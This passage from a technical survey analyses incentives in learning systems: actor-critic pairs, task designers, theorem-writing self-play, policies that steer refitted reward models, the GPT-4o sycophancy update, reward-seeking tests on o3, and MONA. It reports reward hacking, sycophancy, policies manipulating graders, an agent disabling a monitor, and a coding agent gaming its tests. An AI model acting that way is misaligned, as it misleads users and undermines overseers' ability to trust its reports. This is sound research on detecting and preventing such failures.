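The two-critic minimum made a large difference for three robots but did not help the fourth. Later work suggests it is less essential. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested more than 60 agent designs on 14 tasks. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Replacing the two-critic minimum with such general techniques often improved performance.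 No technique was best everywhere, and layer normalisation did poorly on one of the two sets of tasks.

Pessimism can also introduce errors. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that double Q-learning, the older method behind the two-critic approach, tends to underestimate values, and that both overestimates and underestimates can pass from one prediction to the next. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes overestimation to uncertainty in the critic's targets and argues that a simple downward adjustment for that uncertainty is enough to control it.

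If a tester moved the critic's errors to different actions and retrained the actor, the actor would switch to those actions. This would show that the actor seeks high predictions, which is its stated objective, but not that it seeks to *cause* errors. The actor's choices do affect which data the critic receives, but an ordinary actor update does not take that effect into account. The improvements from layer normalisation also fit this simpler explanation, because layer normalisation changes how the networks generalise without changing which part benefits from the errors.

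### When no action can raise the reward

Pfau and Vinyals model adversarial networks as an image game in which the actor cannot affect the reward. If real images and the actor's are equally likely to appear, every policy earns 0.5 on average. Selection among errors also helps to explain why the actor and critic become adversarial in this game.

All the actor's options are therefore equally good, as in the example with four actions, and any preference the critic has among them is an error about what the actor can achieve. Suppose 80% of real images are bright but only 20% of the actor's are. A bright image is then real with probability 0.8, so the critic scores brightness highly. When the actor makes 80% of its images bright, this probability falls to 0.5 and the advantage disappears. The average reward is 0.5 throughout. The critic's scores correctly reflected which images were real, but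 they did not predict the effect of making more images bright.

Pfau and Vinyals need several adjustments to make the match with adversarial networks exact. The actor must not see which image the environment has chosen, or it could copy a real one. It must also not update when the environment shows a real image. The critic must use the discriminator's loss instead of the usual squared error.

This case also shows why the one-agent model from Jørgensen and colleagues does not apply to every actor and critic. Their proof requires the critic to predict the average reward from each action, but here the critic predicts whether an image is real. A single agent that maximised the environment's reward would be indifferent between all images. The trained generator moves towards the real data, which makes sense as a response to the discriminator.

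The comparison also has practical limits. Actor-critic methods often train the critic on stored past actions, but when Pfau and Vinyals trained a discriminator on stored past images, the generator failed to learn even simple distributions correctly.

### A level designer that changes the learned goal

In the experiments described so far, the parts learned from each other's outputs, but one part can also influence another by choosing its training tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether the choice of tasks could change which goal a policy learned. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

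In one of the three simulated environments, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. Only mazes with cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals. If those mazes make up 1% of training, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still get 99% of the available reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best result could therefore produce a mouse with either goal.

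The remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the policy's return. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, and a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. A designer that selects for high regret will pick more mazes with the cheese outside the corner. If these mazes make up half of training, the corner-seeking mouse loses half the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

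In the experiments, the designer was a stored collection of levels that kept those with the highest estimated regret. A simple version could only reuse levels from the original source, while a more flexible version could also edit them. The baseline was *domain randomisation*, which draws levels from a fixed mix.

With the fixed mix, the policy learned the wrong goal in two environments unless about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, and in the third unless about 1% did. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of the regret-based designer led to the intended goal at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. The flexible designer led to the intended goal in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when it could calculate the best possible return exactly.

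Several results support the view that the designer led the policy to pursue cheese by changing the mix of training levels. The fixed mix had the same effect once it contained enough informative levels. When the source contained no informative levels, editing helped only if the edits could create some. In the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the flexible designer did worse than the fixed mix when the designer had to estimate the best return from experience. High returns were rare in the informative levels, which made their regret hard to recognise.

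The task designer changed what the policy sought to control, although the reward for cheese stayed the same. An influence diagram that included the mouse and the maze but not the designer would be identical in every run, so a developer could not tell from it whether the policy would head for the cheese or the corner.

This method may also depend on the designer being short-sighted. The designer's objective is to find levels where the policy has high regret, but training on those levels reduces regret. A designer that accounted for what the policy would learn next might meet its objective better by choosing levels that teach the policy very little.

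### Language models that set their own problems

Language models can also act as task designers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model to write theorems and another to prove them. A computer checked the proofs. The prover made eight attempts at each theorem. If at least one succeeded and the theorem was not among the easiest 30% in its batch, the theorem writer's basic reward was the share of attempts that failed, so a theorem proved in one of the eight attempts earned 7/8.

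With this reward alone, the share of theorems whose conclusions contained an "or" rose to more than 80%. The conclusions also became long and convoluted, and the generated problems did not help the solver make progress on the 3,323 theorems the researchers wanted it to prove. When the researchers added a third copy of the model to score each problem for relevance and clarity, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the original theorems.

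Bailey and colleagues describe the problem-setter's convoluted problems as reward hacking. The reward favours difficult problems immediately, whether or not the solver improves later. This is enough to explain the problems without sabotage, in which the problem-setter would keep the solver from learning so that it continued to find the problems hard. An experimenter could test for sabotage by training the solver on a different problem-setter's theorems. If the original problem-setter still produced convoluted problems, their effect on the solver's learning could not be the reason.

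*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward that depends on how training on a new problem would change the solver. The reward is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, one from a solution to the new problem and one from solutions to reference problems. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, in which case a small training step on the new problem should also improve performance on the reference problems.

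In the theorem-proving version, the problem-setter saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient was to submit the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible problems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a reward for difficulty, the share fell below 1% by iteration 40. Each method had only one run, but the difference is very large.

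Copying stopped being worthwhile when the researchers multiplied the reward by one minus the similarity between the two theorems. A copy with a cosine of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 then earns 0.1, while a newer problem with a cosine of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 earns 0.35. The problem-setter's stated objective includes influencing the solver's learning, and it was surprising that repeating a known theorem satisfied this objective. Because the influence is part of the objective, a single-agent analysis that included the reward calculation would find the incentive to do so.

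Training a model on problems it sets itself can also have effects that neither role's reward favours. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model writes coding problems and solves them. All the models they tested became less safe after this training. In two models followed for 200 steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests tended to fall as training continued. This could be a side effect of training on code rather than of the interaction between the two roles. An experimenter could test this by training the same models for equally long on coding problems written by people.

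## Experiments with policies and reward models in language-model training

In the theorem-proving experiments, a computer could check every proof, but most answers from a language model have no such check, so developers rely on a reward model. In iterative RLHF, they refit the reward model on the policy's own answers. A policy could therefore in principle gain by producing answers that lead the next reward model to give higher scores.

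### Frozen and refitted reward models

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems usually keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 2 and an answer full of bullet points is worth 1, but the reward model scores them 2 and 3. If developers freeze the reward model, the policy learns to write bullet-point answers and keeps writing them. If they instead refit the reward model on ratings of the policy's new answers, the many low ratings for bullet-point answers bring their score down to 1, and the policy returns to ordinary answers.

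Refitting does not always work this well. A small reward model may be unable to lower its score for bullet points without raising its score for something else, such as long answers. It may also forget what it learned from answers that are no longer in its training data. The policy can then move from one overrated kind of answer to another.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader. They call this kind of failure *alignment collapse*, in which ordinary training does not reach the outcome the policy would reach if its updates accounted for the reward model's reaction.

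The paper gives two explanations of the cause. According to its abstract, feedback on the exploitative answers reinforces the reward model's errors. According to an appendix, the reward model may correct an error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers that the reward model has not learned to score accurately. The second explanation fits the experiments better because their labels are accurate, so training on an overrated answer should usually lower its score.

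An ordinary update ignores the policy's effect on what the reward model learns, so collapse is not control-seeking over the reward model. The incentive to steer the reward model is present but hidden, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy would behave better if training revealed this incentive.

### The effective reward

Their argument rewrites the steering term, the part of the leader's gradient that comes from the follower's reaction, as a bonus or penalty for each answer. It uses *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model's parameters would move if its training data contained slightly more of one example. For an answer y, the influence is

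I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

Here ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the reward model's loss on that answer, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter.

Let r(y) be the reward model's score for the answer, and let ḡ be the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The *effective reward* is then

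r̃(y) = r(y) + ḡ · I(y)

The second term estimates how much the policy's average score would rise if the reward model trained on slightly more answers like y. Gauthier and colleagues prove that an ordinary policy update on the effective reward follows the leader's full gradient. The policy can therefore follow this gradient without planning or modelling the reward model, because only the number it receives for each answer changes.

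The proof assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so the reward model has a single best response. A similar formula holds when people compare two answers instead of rating one. The reward model's error is then its overconfidence, so if it predicts that 80% of people will prefer an answer and only 60% do, the error is 0.2.

### Why the steering term can be a penalty

Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that adds an approximation of the effective reward's extra term to the policy's objective, and they expect it to improve alignment. However, the effective reward looks dangerous because it favours answers that make the reward model give higher scores. They describe the extra term as a bonus for samples that push the reward model towards overestimating them.

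The explanation is that the reward model learns from labels. If its loss is half the squared difference between its score r(y) and the label U(y), the steering term becomes

ḡ · I(y) = −(r(y) − U(y)) × c(y)

where c(y) = ḡ · H⁻¹∇r(y). The number c(y) measures how much the policy's average score rises when training pulls up the score of y.

Suppose c(y) is 0.5. If an answer scores 3 but its label is 1, the steering term is −2 × 0.5 = −1, because producing the answer leads to a correction that lowers future scores. If the answer scores 1 and its label is 3, the term is +1, because the correction raises future scores. A policy that accounts for these corrections still gains from a reward model that gives high scores, but here producing overrated answers is a bad way to get one.

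The sign of the steering term therefore depends on two conditions, one of which is that the labels are accurate. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 1, but raters give it 3 and the reward model currently gives it 2. The steering term is −(2 − 3) × 0.5 = +0.5, so it favours flattery. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overestimation. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that such a policy corrects itself, unless the raters also overestimate flattering answers.

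The other condition is that c(y) is positive, which can fail even when every label is correct.

### A leader that gains from bad answers

In a constructed example, the reward model has a single weight w. It gives a polite answer a score of w and a rude one a score of −w. Polite answers are really worth 0.5 and rude ones −3, and the labels are exact. The policy writes a rude answer with probability p. The weight that minimises the reward model's average squared error is

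w = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 3 × p = 0.5 + 2.5p

Rude answers get such bad ratings that the reward model gives politeness more weight, which raises the score of polite answers.

An ordinary policy treats w as fixed, so it stops writing rude answers, and its average score and true value are both 0.5. A leader that accounts for the refit maximises (1 − 2p) × (0.5 + 2.5p), which is highest at p = 0.15. Its average score is higher, at 0.61, but its true value is lower, at −0.025. The table shows why the leader stays at this value of p.

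| Answer | Score | True value | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.875 | 0.5 | −0.263 | 0.613 |
| Rude | −0.875 | −3 | +1.488 | 0.613 |

The reward model overrates rude answers, but they earn a large bonus because the ratings they receive make polite answers look better. If an experimenter fixed w at 0.875 and retrained the policy, the policy would stop writing rude answers. The leader therefore seeks control over the reward model in the counterfactual sense, even with accurate labels and a reward model that has a single best response.

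Accounting for influence on the reward model can thus make a policy less safe. In the example, this happens because one weight has to cover two kinds of answer. If the reward model had a separate parameter for each kind, it would fit both values exactly and the steering term would be zero. Limited capacity also made collapse likely in the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, so their correction matters most where the sign of the exact term is uncertain.

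Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that developers could detect collapse by checking whether the steering term is still nonzero at the end of ordinary training. In this example, that check would give a false alarm. When the policy writes only polite answers, its true value is as high as possible, but the steering term still favours rude ones.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed correction, *foresighted policy optimisation*, avoids the problem in the rude-answer example because it only approximates the steering term. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues ignore H and replace ḡ with the gradient of the answer's own score. The correction becomes

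−γ × (r(y) − U(y)) × |∇r(y)|²

where γ sets its strength. A squared length cannot be negative, so overrated answers never get a bonus if the labels are accurate. The approximation drops the leader's interest in raising the scores of *other* answers, which was the reason to write rude ones.

With γ = 1, the correction in the example is −2.125 for a rude answer and −0.375 for a polite one. Adding these to the scores gives −3 and 0.5, which are the true values. The correction works here by replacing the scores with the true values, and anyone who had those values could train the policy on them directly.

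Gauthier and colleagues therefore built a second version, called lookahead, which does not need the true values when choosing answers. It compares the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest refit lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated, so it gets a penalty. If the refit raised the score, the answer gets a bonus.

### Results in two toy environments

The first experiment replaced answers with lists of 50 numbers. True utility peaked at 10 when the first three numbers were 2 and the other 47 were 0. The reward model could only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, so it could not represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training moved those 47 numbers further from 0, which earned high scores from the reward model but lowered true utility. With the correction, the policy ended close to the peak.

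This result provides little evidence about foresight, because the correction used the true utility. At the peak, the squared length of the list is 12 and γ is 0.1, so the correction is −1.2 × (score − true utility). Adding the score gives 1.2 × true utility − 0.2 × score, so near the right answer the policy was training mostly on the true utility.

In the second experiment, the list had ten numbers and the reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model trained on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged to it. Results were similar across five random seeds. The correction again used the true utility.

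Gauthier and colleagues also changed the reward model while keeping ordinary training:

- Hidden layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse.
- Increasing the memory from one sample to 500 did not consistently prevent it.
- Keeping every past sample allowed the policy to approach the best point.

These results suggest that the collapse came largely from a reward model that was too small or forgot too much. A developer could address both problems without giving the policy any information about how the reward model learns.

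The strong convexity assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked. Ignoring H still barely changed the direction of the correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But this policy put nearly all its probability on one action, so the gradient of the average score was nearly the same as the gradient of that action's score. In a language model, which answers many different prompts, the two gradients can point in opposite directions, as they do for rude answers.

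### Results with a language model

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, as the policy. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters and preferred answers to which it assigned higher probability. The reward model was a smaller network, and only its last layer was trained.

Training lasted 500 rounds, each with one prompt. In every round, the policy wrote eight short answers, the method selected one, and the policy trained to reproduce it. The reward model then trained on the simulated rater's preference between that answer and a reference answer. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest score, while the corrected methods added a correction to each score before selecting.

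Gauthier and colleagues tested the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model judged the answers in pairs, without information about which method had produced each one.

| Comparison | First method wins | Second method wins | Ties | First method's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
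| Lookahead correction vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences vs lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first correction used the simulated rater to assess all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas ordinary training used the rater only to train the reward model. This extra information could explain much of the difference. The lookahead correction is a fairer test of the idea, and its advantage is small. Its estimates seem to work, since they had the right sign in 92.7% of cases. The lookahead correction changed which answer training selected in 224 of the 500 rounds.

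The reported p-value for the lookahead result is 0.029, but it accounts only for variation between questions. All training runs used the same random seed, so another seed could plausibly reverse such a small difference.

The test also differed from training in what it rewarded, since the simulated rater preferred probable text while the judge scored answers for truthfulness. The judge was told to penalise confident falsehoods, which may favour a cautious model. In the paper's selected examples, the policy trained with true preferences declined to say whether common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the ordinary policy correctly answered that none do. All three policies scored about 49% on a general knowledge test, so the corrections do not seem to have damaged their knowledge.

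The experiment did not include a run with a frozen reward model, so it cannot show whether refitting helped. It also does not isolate the policy's influence on the reward model, which would require a control run with answers from a different policy.

### Cooper

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the missing comparison between frozen and updated reward models, using mathematical problems. The reward model takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and scores the solution by how likely it is to be correct. The policy generates 16 solutions to each problem and is trained on their relative scores.

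The method updates the reward model at every step with a pair of solutions. A rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the policy's attempts. A second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher. The checker suits this role because it rarely accepts a wrong solution. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, although it missed 204 other correct ones, mostly because of their format.

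With a frozen reward model, training collapsed near step 120. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, while the reward rose almost to its maximum of 1. When the policy and reward model were updated together, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table shows the final MATH500 accuracy for two small policies.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
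|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 58.05% | 34.88% |

Updating the reward model made a very large difference compared with freezing it, but a difference of only about half a percentage point compared with using the checker alone. The updated reward model also received new judgments from the checker during reinforcement learning, whereas the frozen one had learned from the checker's judgments only beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that fresh, reliable corrections prevent collapse, but not that the reward model must learn from the current policy's answers. A control run could test this by updating the reward model with equally reliable pairs from another policy.

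Testing the reward model alone would not have predicted the collapse. Before training, it judged 89.4% of solutions correctly on a separate benchmark, better than the other verifiers compared. During joint training, its accuracy stayed near 89.7%. A benchmark average shows little about the particular errors a policy will find, which is why two reward models with almost the same accuracy could lead to very different policies.

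### Why the two papers differ on refitting

Hong and colleagues compare refitting with freezing, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compare ordinary refitting with refitting plus a correction. Refitting could be much better than freezing and still leave errors that a correction would reduce.

They differ on whether ordinary refitting is stable. Label quality cannot explain the difference, because the labels in the toy environments were exact. The size of the reward model is a more likely reason. The collapse in the neural-network environment occurred with 32 units per layer and largely disappeared with 256, while Cooper's reward model has about 1.5 billion parameters. Cooper's model can also compare each solution with a reference answer. Its training pairs differ mainly in whether the answer is correct, so it has less opportunity to learn an irrelevant feature.

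Cooper may not succeed on questions without a right answer. If raters prefer flattering answers, frequent refitting will teach the reward model that preference more accurately, and a larger network or longer memory will not remove it.

### Which part is the leader

Researchers disagree about which part leads. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two methods from 2024, STA-RLHF and SPAC, that make the policy the leader, as Gauthier and colleagues do. Garrido-Merchán instead makes the leader the designer, who chooses the reward model and the penalty for drifting from the original policy. In this model, the policy is the follower, and reward hacking is its best response to a badly specified reward.

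Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, also have the provider of the reward model move first. In their example, a policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the provider uses these values as rewards, the policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because a penalty limits how far it moves from its original behaviour. If the provider exaggerates the difference by using rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69%, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

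This leader distorts the reward, but the user benefits because the leader's objective is the user's real value. In the rude-answer example, the leader's objective is the reward model's score, and steering makes its answers worse. Whether steering is safe therefore depends on the leader's objective as well as on how accurately the leader predicts the follower.

In a third arrangement, both players are policies. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a fixed group of preference models. The leader writes an answer, and the follower writes an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible about which answer is better. The leader learns to write answers that keep disagreement low. The aim is to find comparisons that the preference models get wrong, so that people can label them. In small experiments with a simulated rater, the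 trained policies found more of these errors than untrained ones. Neither policy can steer the preference models during the game, because those models do not learn until it is over.

Garrido-Merchán's account suggests a way to decide which part to treat as the leader and which as the follower. The follower is the part that trains until it settles between the other's updates. The designer therefore leads if developers freeze the reward model and train the policy to convergence, while the policy leads if they refit the reward model almost completely after each small policy update. Many real pipelines probably lie between these cases, with long periods of policy training between refits, so an incentive analysis that assumes a single order could miss one direction of influence.

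### Whether later training stages side with the grader

A policy whose scores rise may have learned to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever its grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

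The post accompanies the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study separates the two possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that present the new belief as fact. In one illustration, the documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python.

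If the model starts to write list comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them. To distinguish these explanations, the documents have to describe a conflict between what earns reward and what users like.

| What the documents state | A model that seeks reward writes | A model that serves the user writes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers list comprehensions | List comprehensions | Possibly list comprehensions |
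| The grader prefers list comprehensions, and the user prefers loops | List comprehensions | Loops |

Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. This is therefore better evidence about the model's goal than a rising score, because the score would rise in either case. The method is similar to the counterfactual test for control-seeking, except that it changes the model's beliefs instead of changing the environment and repeating the whole training run.

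The result concerns what the model pursues and doesn't show whether it tries to change the grader. A model could follow its grader's preferences closely without doing anything to influence what the next grader learns. To test for such influence, an experimenter could teach one version of a model that its answers will train the next grader and another version that they will not. It would be evidence of control-seeking if only the first version gave up some immediate reward to produce answers that would make the next grader give higher scores.

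The same method might distinguish different causes of sycophancy. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could probably measure sycophancy, but said the team had not explored such uses much.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model shows how hard its causes are to separate without such a test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

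The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this signal was often useful, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI had said earlier that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

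The case shows that a change to the mix of reward signals can coincide with a large, unintended change in a deployed model's behaviour. It also illustrates the problem of inaccurate labels, because a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment, which may not mean the answer was good for them.

At least two explanations fit these facts. The simpler one is that users rated agreeable answers higher, so training made such answers more common. This is overfitting to feedback, and it does not require the answers to influence anyone's future ratings. The other is that agreeable answers also changed users, perhaps by making them expect more praise, and training favoured these answers partly because the changed users then gave better ratings. Only the second explanation involves control-seeking over users or the reward signal.

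The new model was already sycophantic when OpenAI released it, which rules out one version of the second explanation, that the model's own effect on users' ratings caused the behaviour. Earlier versions might still have influenced the ratings that trained it. Willison (2025) notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. These would have given such a feedback loop several chances to operate, but they are not evidence that it did.

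Withdrawing the update also does not show whether overfitting to feedback or control-seeking caused the sycophancy, because restoring the old model would remove the behaviour whatever its cause. OpenAI would have to repeat the training while preventing the model's answers from affecting later ratings. For example, it could train two copies of the model over several rounds of updates, one on ratings from that copy's own users and the other on ratings from users who had talked only to a different model. If both became equally sycophantic, overfitting to feedback would be enough to explain the behaviour. If the first became much more sycophantic, and the difference disappeared when its answers could no longer affect later ratings, that would be evidence of control-seeking.

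## Proposed repairs to incentive analysis, and objections to it

Incentive analysis avoids the repeated training that such experiments require, so researchers have tried to repair it for systems whose parts all learn. Some repairs check or change the diagram, while others change the training method so that the single-agent test gives a reliable result.

### Checking or simplifying the diagram

Before relying on a diagram, a developer can test whether any rule shown as fixed in the diagram adapts when another rule changes. This takes fewer experiments than discovering a whole diagram, because only the rules for chance and utility nodes need testing. In the panda example, the developer could simulate users whose opinions never change, retrain the click predictor on them, and see whether its predictions change. If the predictions change, the diagram is unsafe to use.

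This check would have shown that the diagrams of both the recommender and the actor-critic pair were misleading. Kenton and colleagues think such experiments are most promising where they are easy to run, as in software simulations. But if a diagram fails the check, the developer learns only that it is unreliable, and still needs another way to find out what the system has an incentive to control.

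Merging the parts into one agent can provide that answer. This works for the actor-critic pair because Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the one-agent model makes the same predictions as the detailed one, so the path test applies to the merged model as usual. But each new kind of system needs its own proof. A proof for a policy and a reward model, for instance, would have to account for the periods between refits, when the reward model does not adapt.

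### Incentives for several agents

A more ambitious repair is to define control incentives for diagrams with several agents. Hammond and colleagues developed much of what this requires in their work on *causal games*, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities, and its decision rule may depend on the other agents' rules. They give a graphical criterion for which rules matter to an agent's best response, and prove that it is sound and complete. Since a game may have several equilibria, they ask questions about all of them, such as whether fixing a variable would raise an agent's expected payoff in every equilibrium.

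In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) add a way to describe changes that only some agents can respond to. Earlier work assumed that either every agent adapts to a change or none does. Mishra and colleagues prove that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. Their approach can describe the lever experiment both when only the critic retrains after the wires are swapped and when both parts retrain.

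These tools describe games precisely, but they do not include a test for control incentives. Researchers have been working towards one since at least 2019, when *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* announced a second part on several actions and agents. The proofs in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) and by Everitt and colleagues (2021) cover only a single decision. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues report a complete criterion for useful information, but not for control incentives. It applies to a single agent that makes several decisions and remembers enough of its past. They leave control incentives for several agents to future work.

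Searches of the literature up to late 2026 found no proof of a control-incentive criterion for several agents. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) gives a related graphical criterion for when variables in a game at equilibrium are statistically independent, but it does not cover control incentives. The criterion is sound but not complete, and its soundness proof assumes that the equations in every loop have exactly one solution.

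The lever example suggests that a definition might let the critic adapt. Under the single-agent definition, with the critic's predictions fixed, there is no incentive to control the lamp. Suppose instead that an experimenter keeps the lamp red throughout training, even when the actor pulls the right lever. A red lamp brings a reward of only 1, so the critic learns to predict 1 for that lever and the actor's score falls from 3 to 1. Under a definition that let the critic adapt, there would therefore be an incentive to control the lamp.

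This definition is only a sketch. In a game with several equilibria, the retrained parts might settle in a different one, and the actor's score could change for reasons unrelated to the lamp. Without a graphical criterion, the developer would also have to retrain the system to apply the definition, which loses the main advantage of using a diagram.

### Path-specific objectives

Instead of analysing a dangerous incentive, a developer can try to remove it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* does this for parts of the environment that it calls *delicate*, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political beliefs are an example. Training scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. For an action a and a default action ā, the objective is

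E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the value the delicate part would have had under ā. The agent's real effect on Z no longer enters the score, so no path runs from the action through Z to the utility.

In the paper's main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, training scores the short path as if the person were still there, so taking it earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short path, because it responds to the person's position without trying to change it.

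The guarantee depends on where the default value comes from. If the default value depends on anything the agent's action affects, the path reopens. If it depends on the agent's current policy, the usual proofs that training converges no longer apply. For effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone cannot determine the objective's value, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

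These requirements restrict what the other learned parts may learn from. The paper treats the separately trained click predictor as a special case of its method, in which a frozen model of the user's preferences supplies the default. If a developer instead refitted that model every month on users who had been reading the recommended posts, the default would depend on the policy. The incentive to change users' preferences would then return, although ordinary updates might hide it.

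Removing an incentive also makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are harmless, a condition the paper calls *stability*. The researchers tested this on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. They changed the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders, which is where the incentive had been revealed. Across 100 runs, users' interests drifted more slowly, and the recommenders were about as accurate as before. The interests still drifted because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the site, slowed learning and so reduced the drift at first, but eventually increased the drift.

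### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the single-agent criterion to design MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method for AI agents. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan whose steps would not work separately. For example, an agent might first disable a monitor and then do what the monitor would have penalised.

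Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it to increase only

r_i^I + r_i^A

where r_i^I is the immediate reward for step i, and r_i^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

Theorem 3.1 compares the incentives under the two methods. Suppose action a_i leads to state s_i, which is followed by states s_{i+1} to s_T.

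| Training method | Control incentive on | No control incentive on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | All states and rewards from step i to step T | None of these |
| MONA | s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A | All states and rewards from step i+1 to step T |

The proof uses the path test. Under ordinary training, a path runs from a_i through each later state to that state's reward. Under MONA, the later rewards are not utilities for a_i, and the later states do not affect any of its utilities, so no path from a_i to its utilities runs through the later states. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for instance by misleading the overseer about what the action will achieve.

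Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

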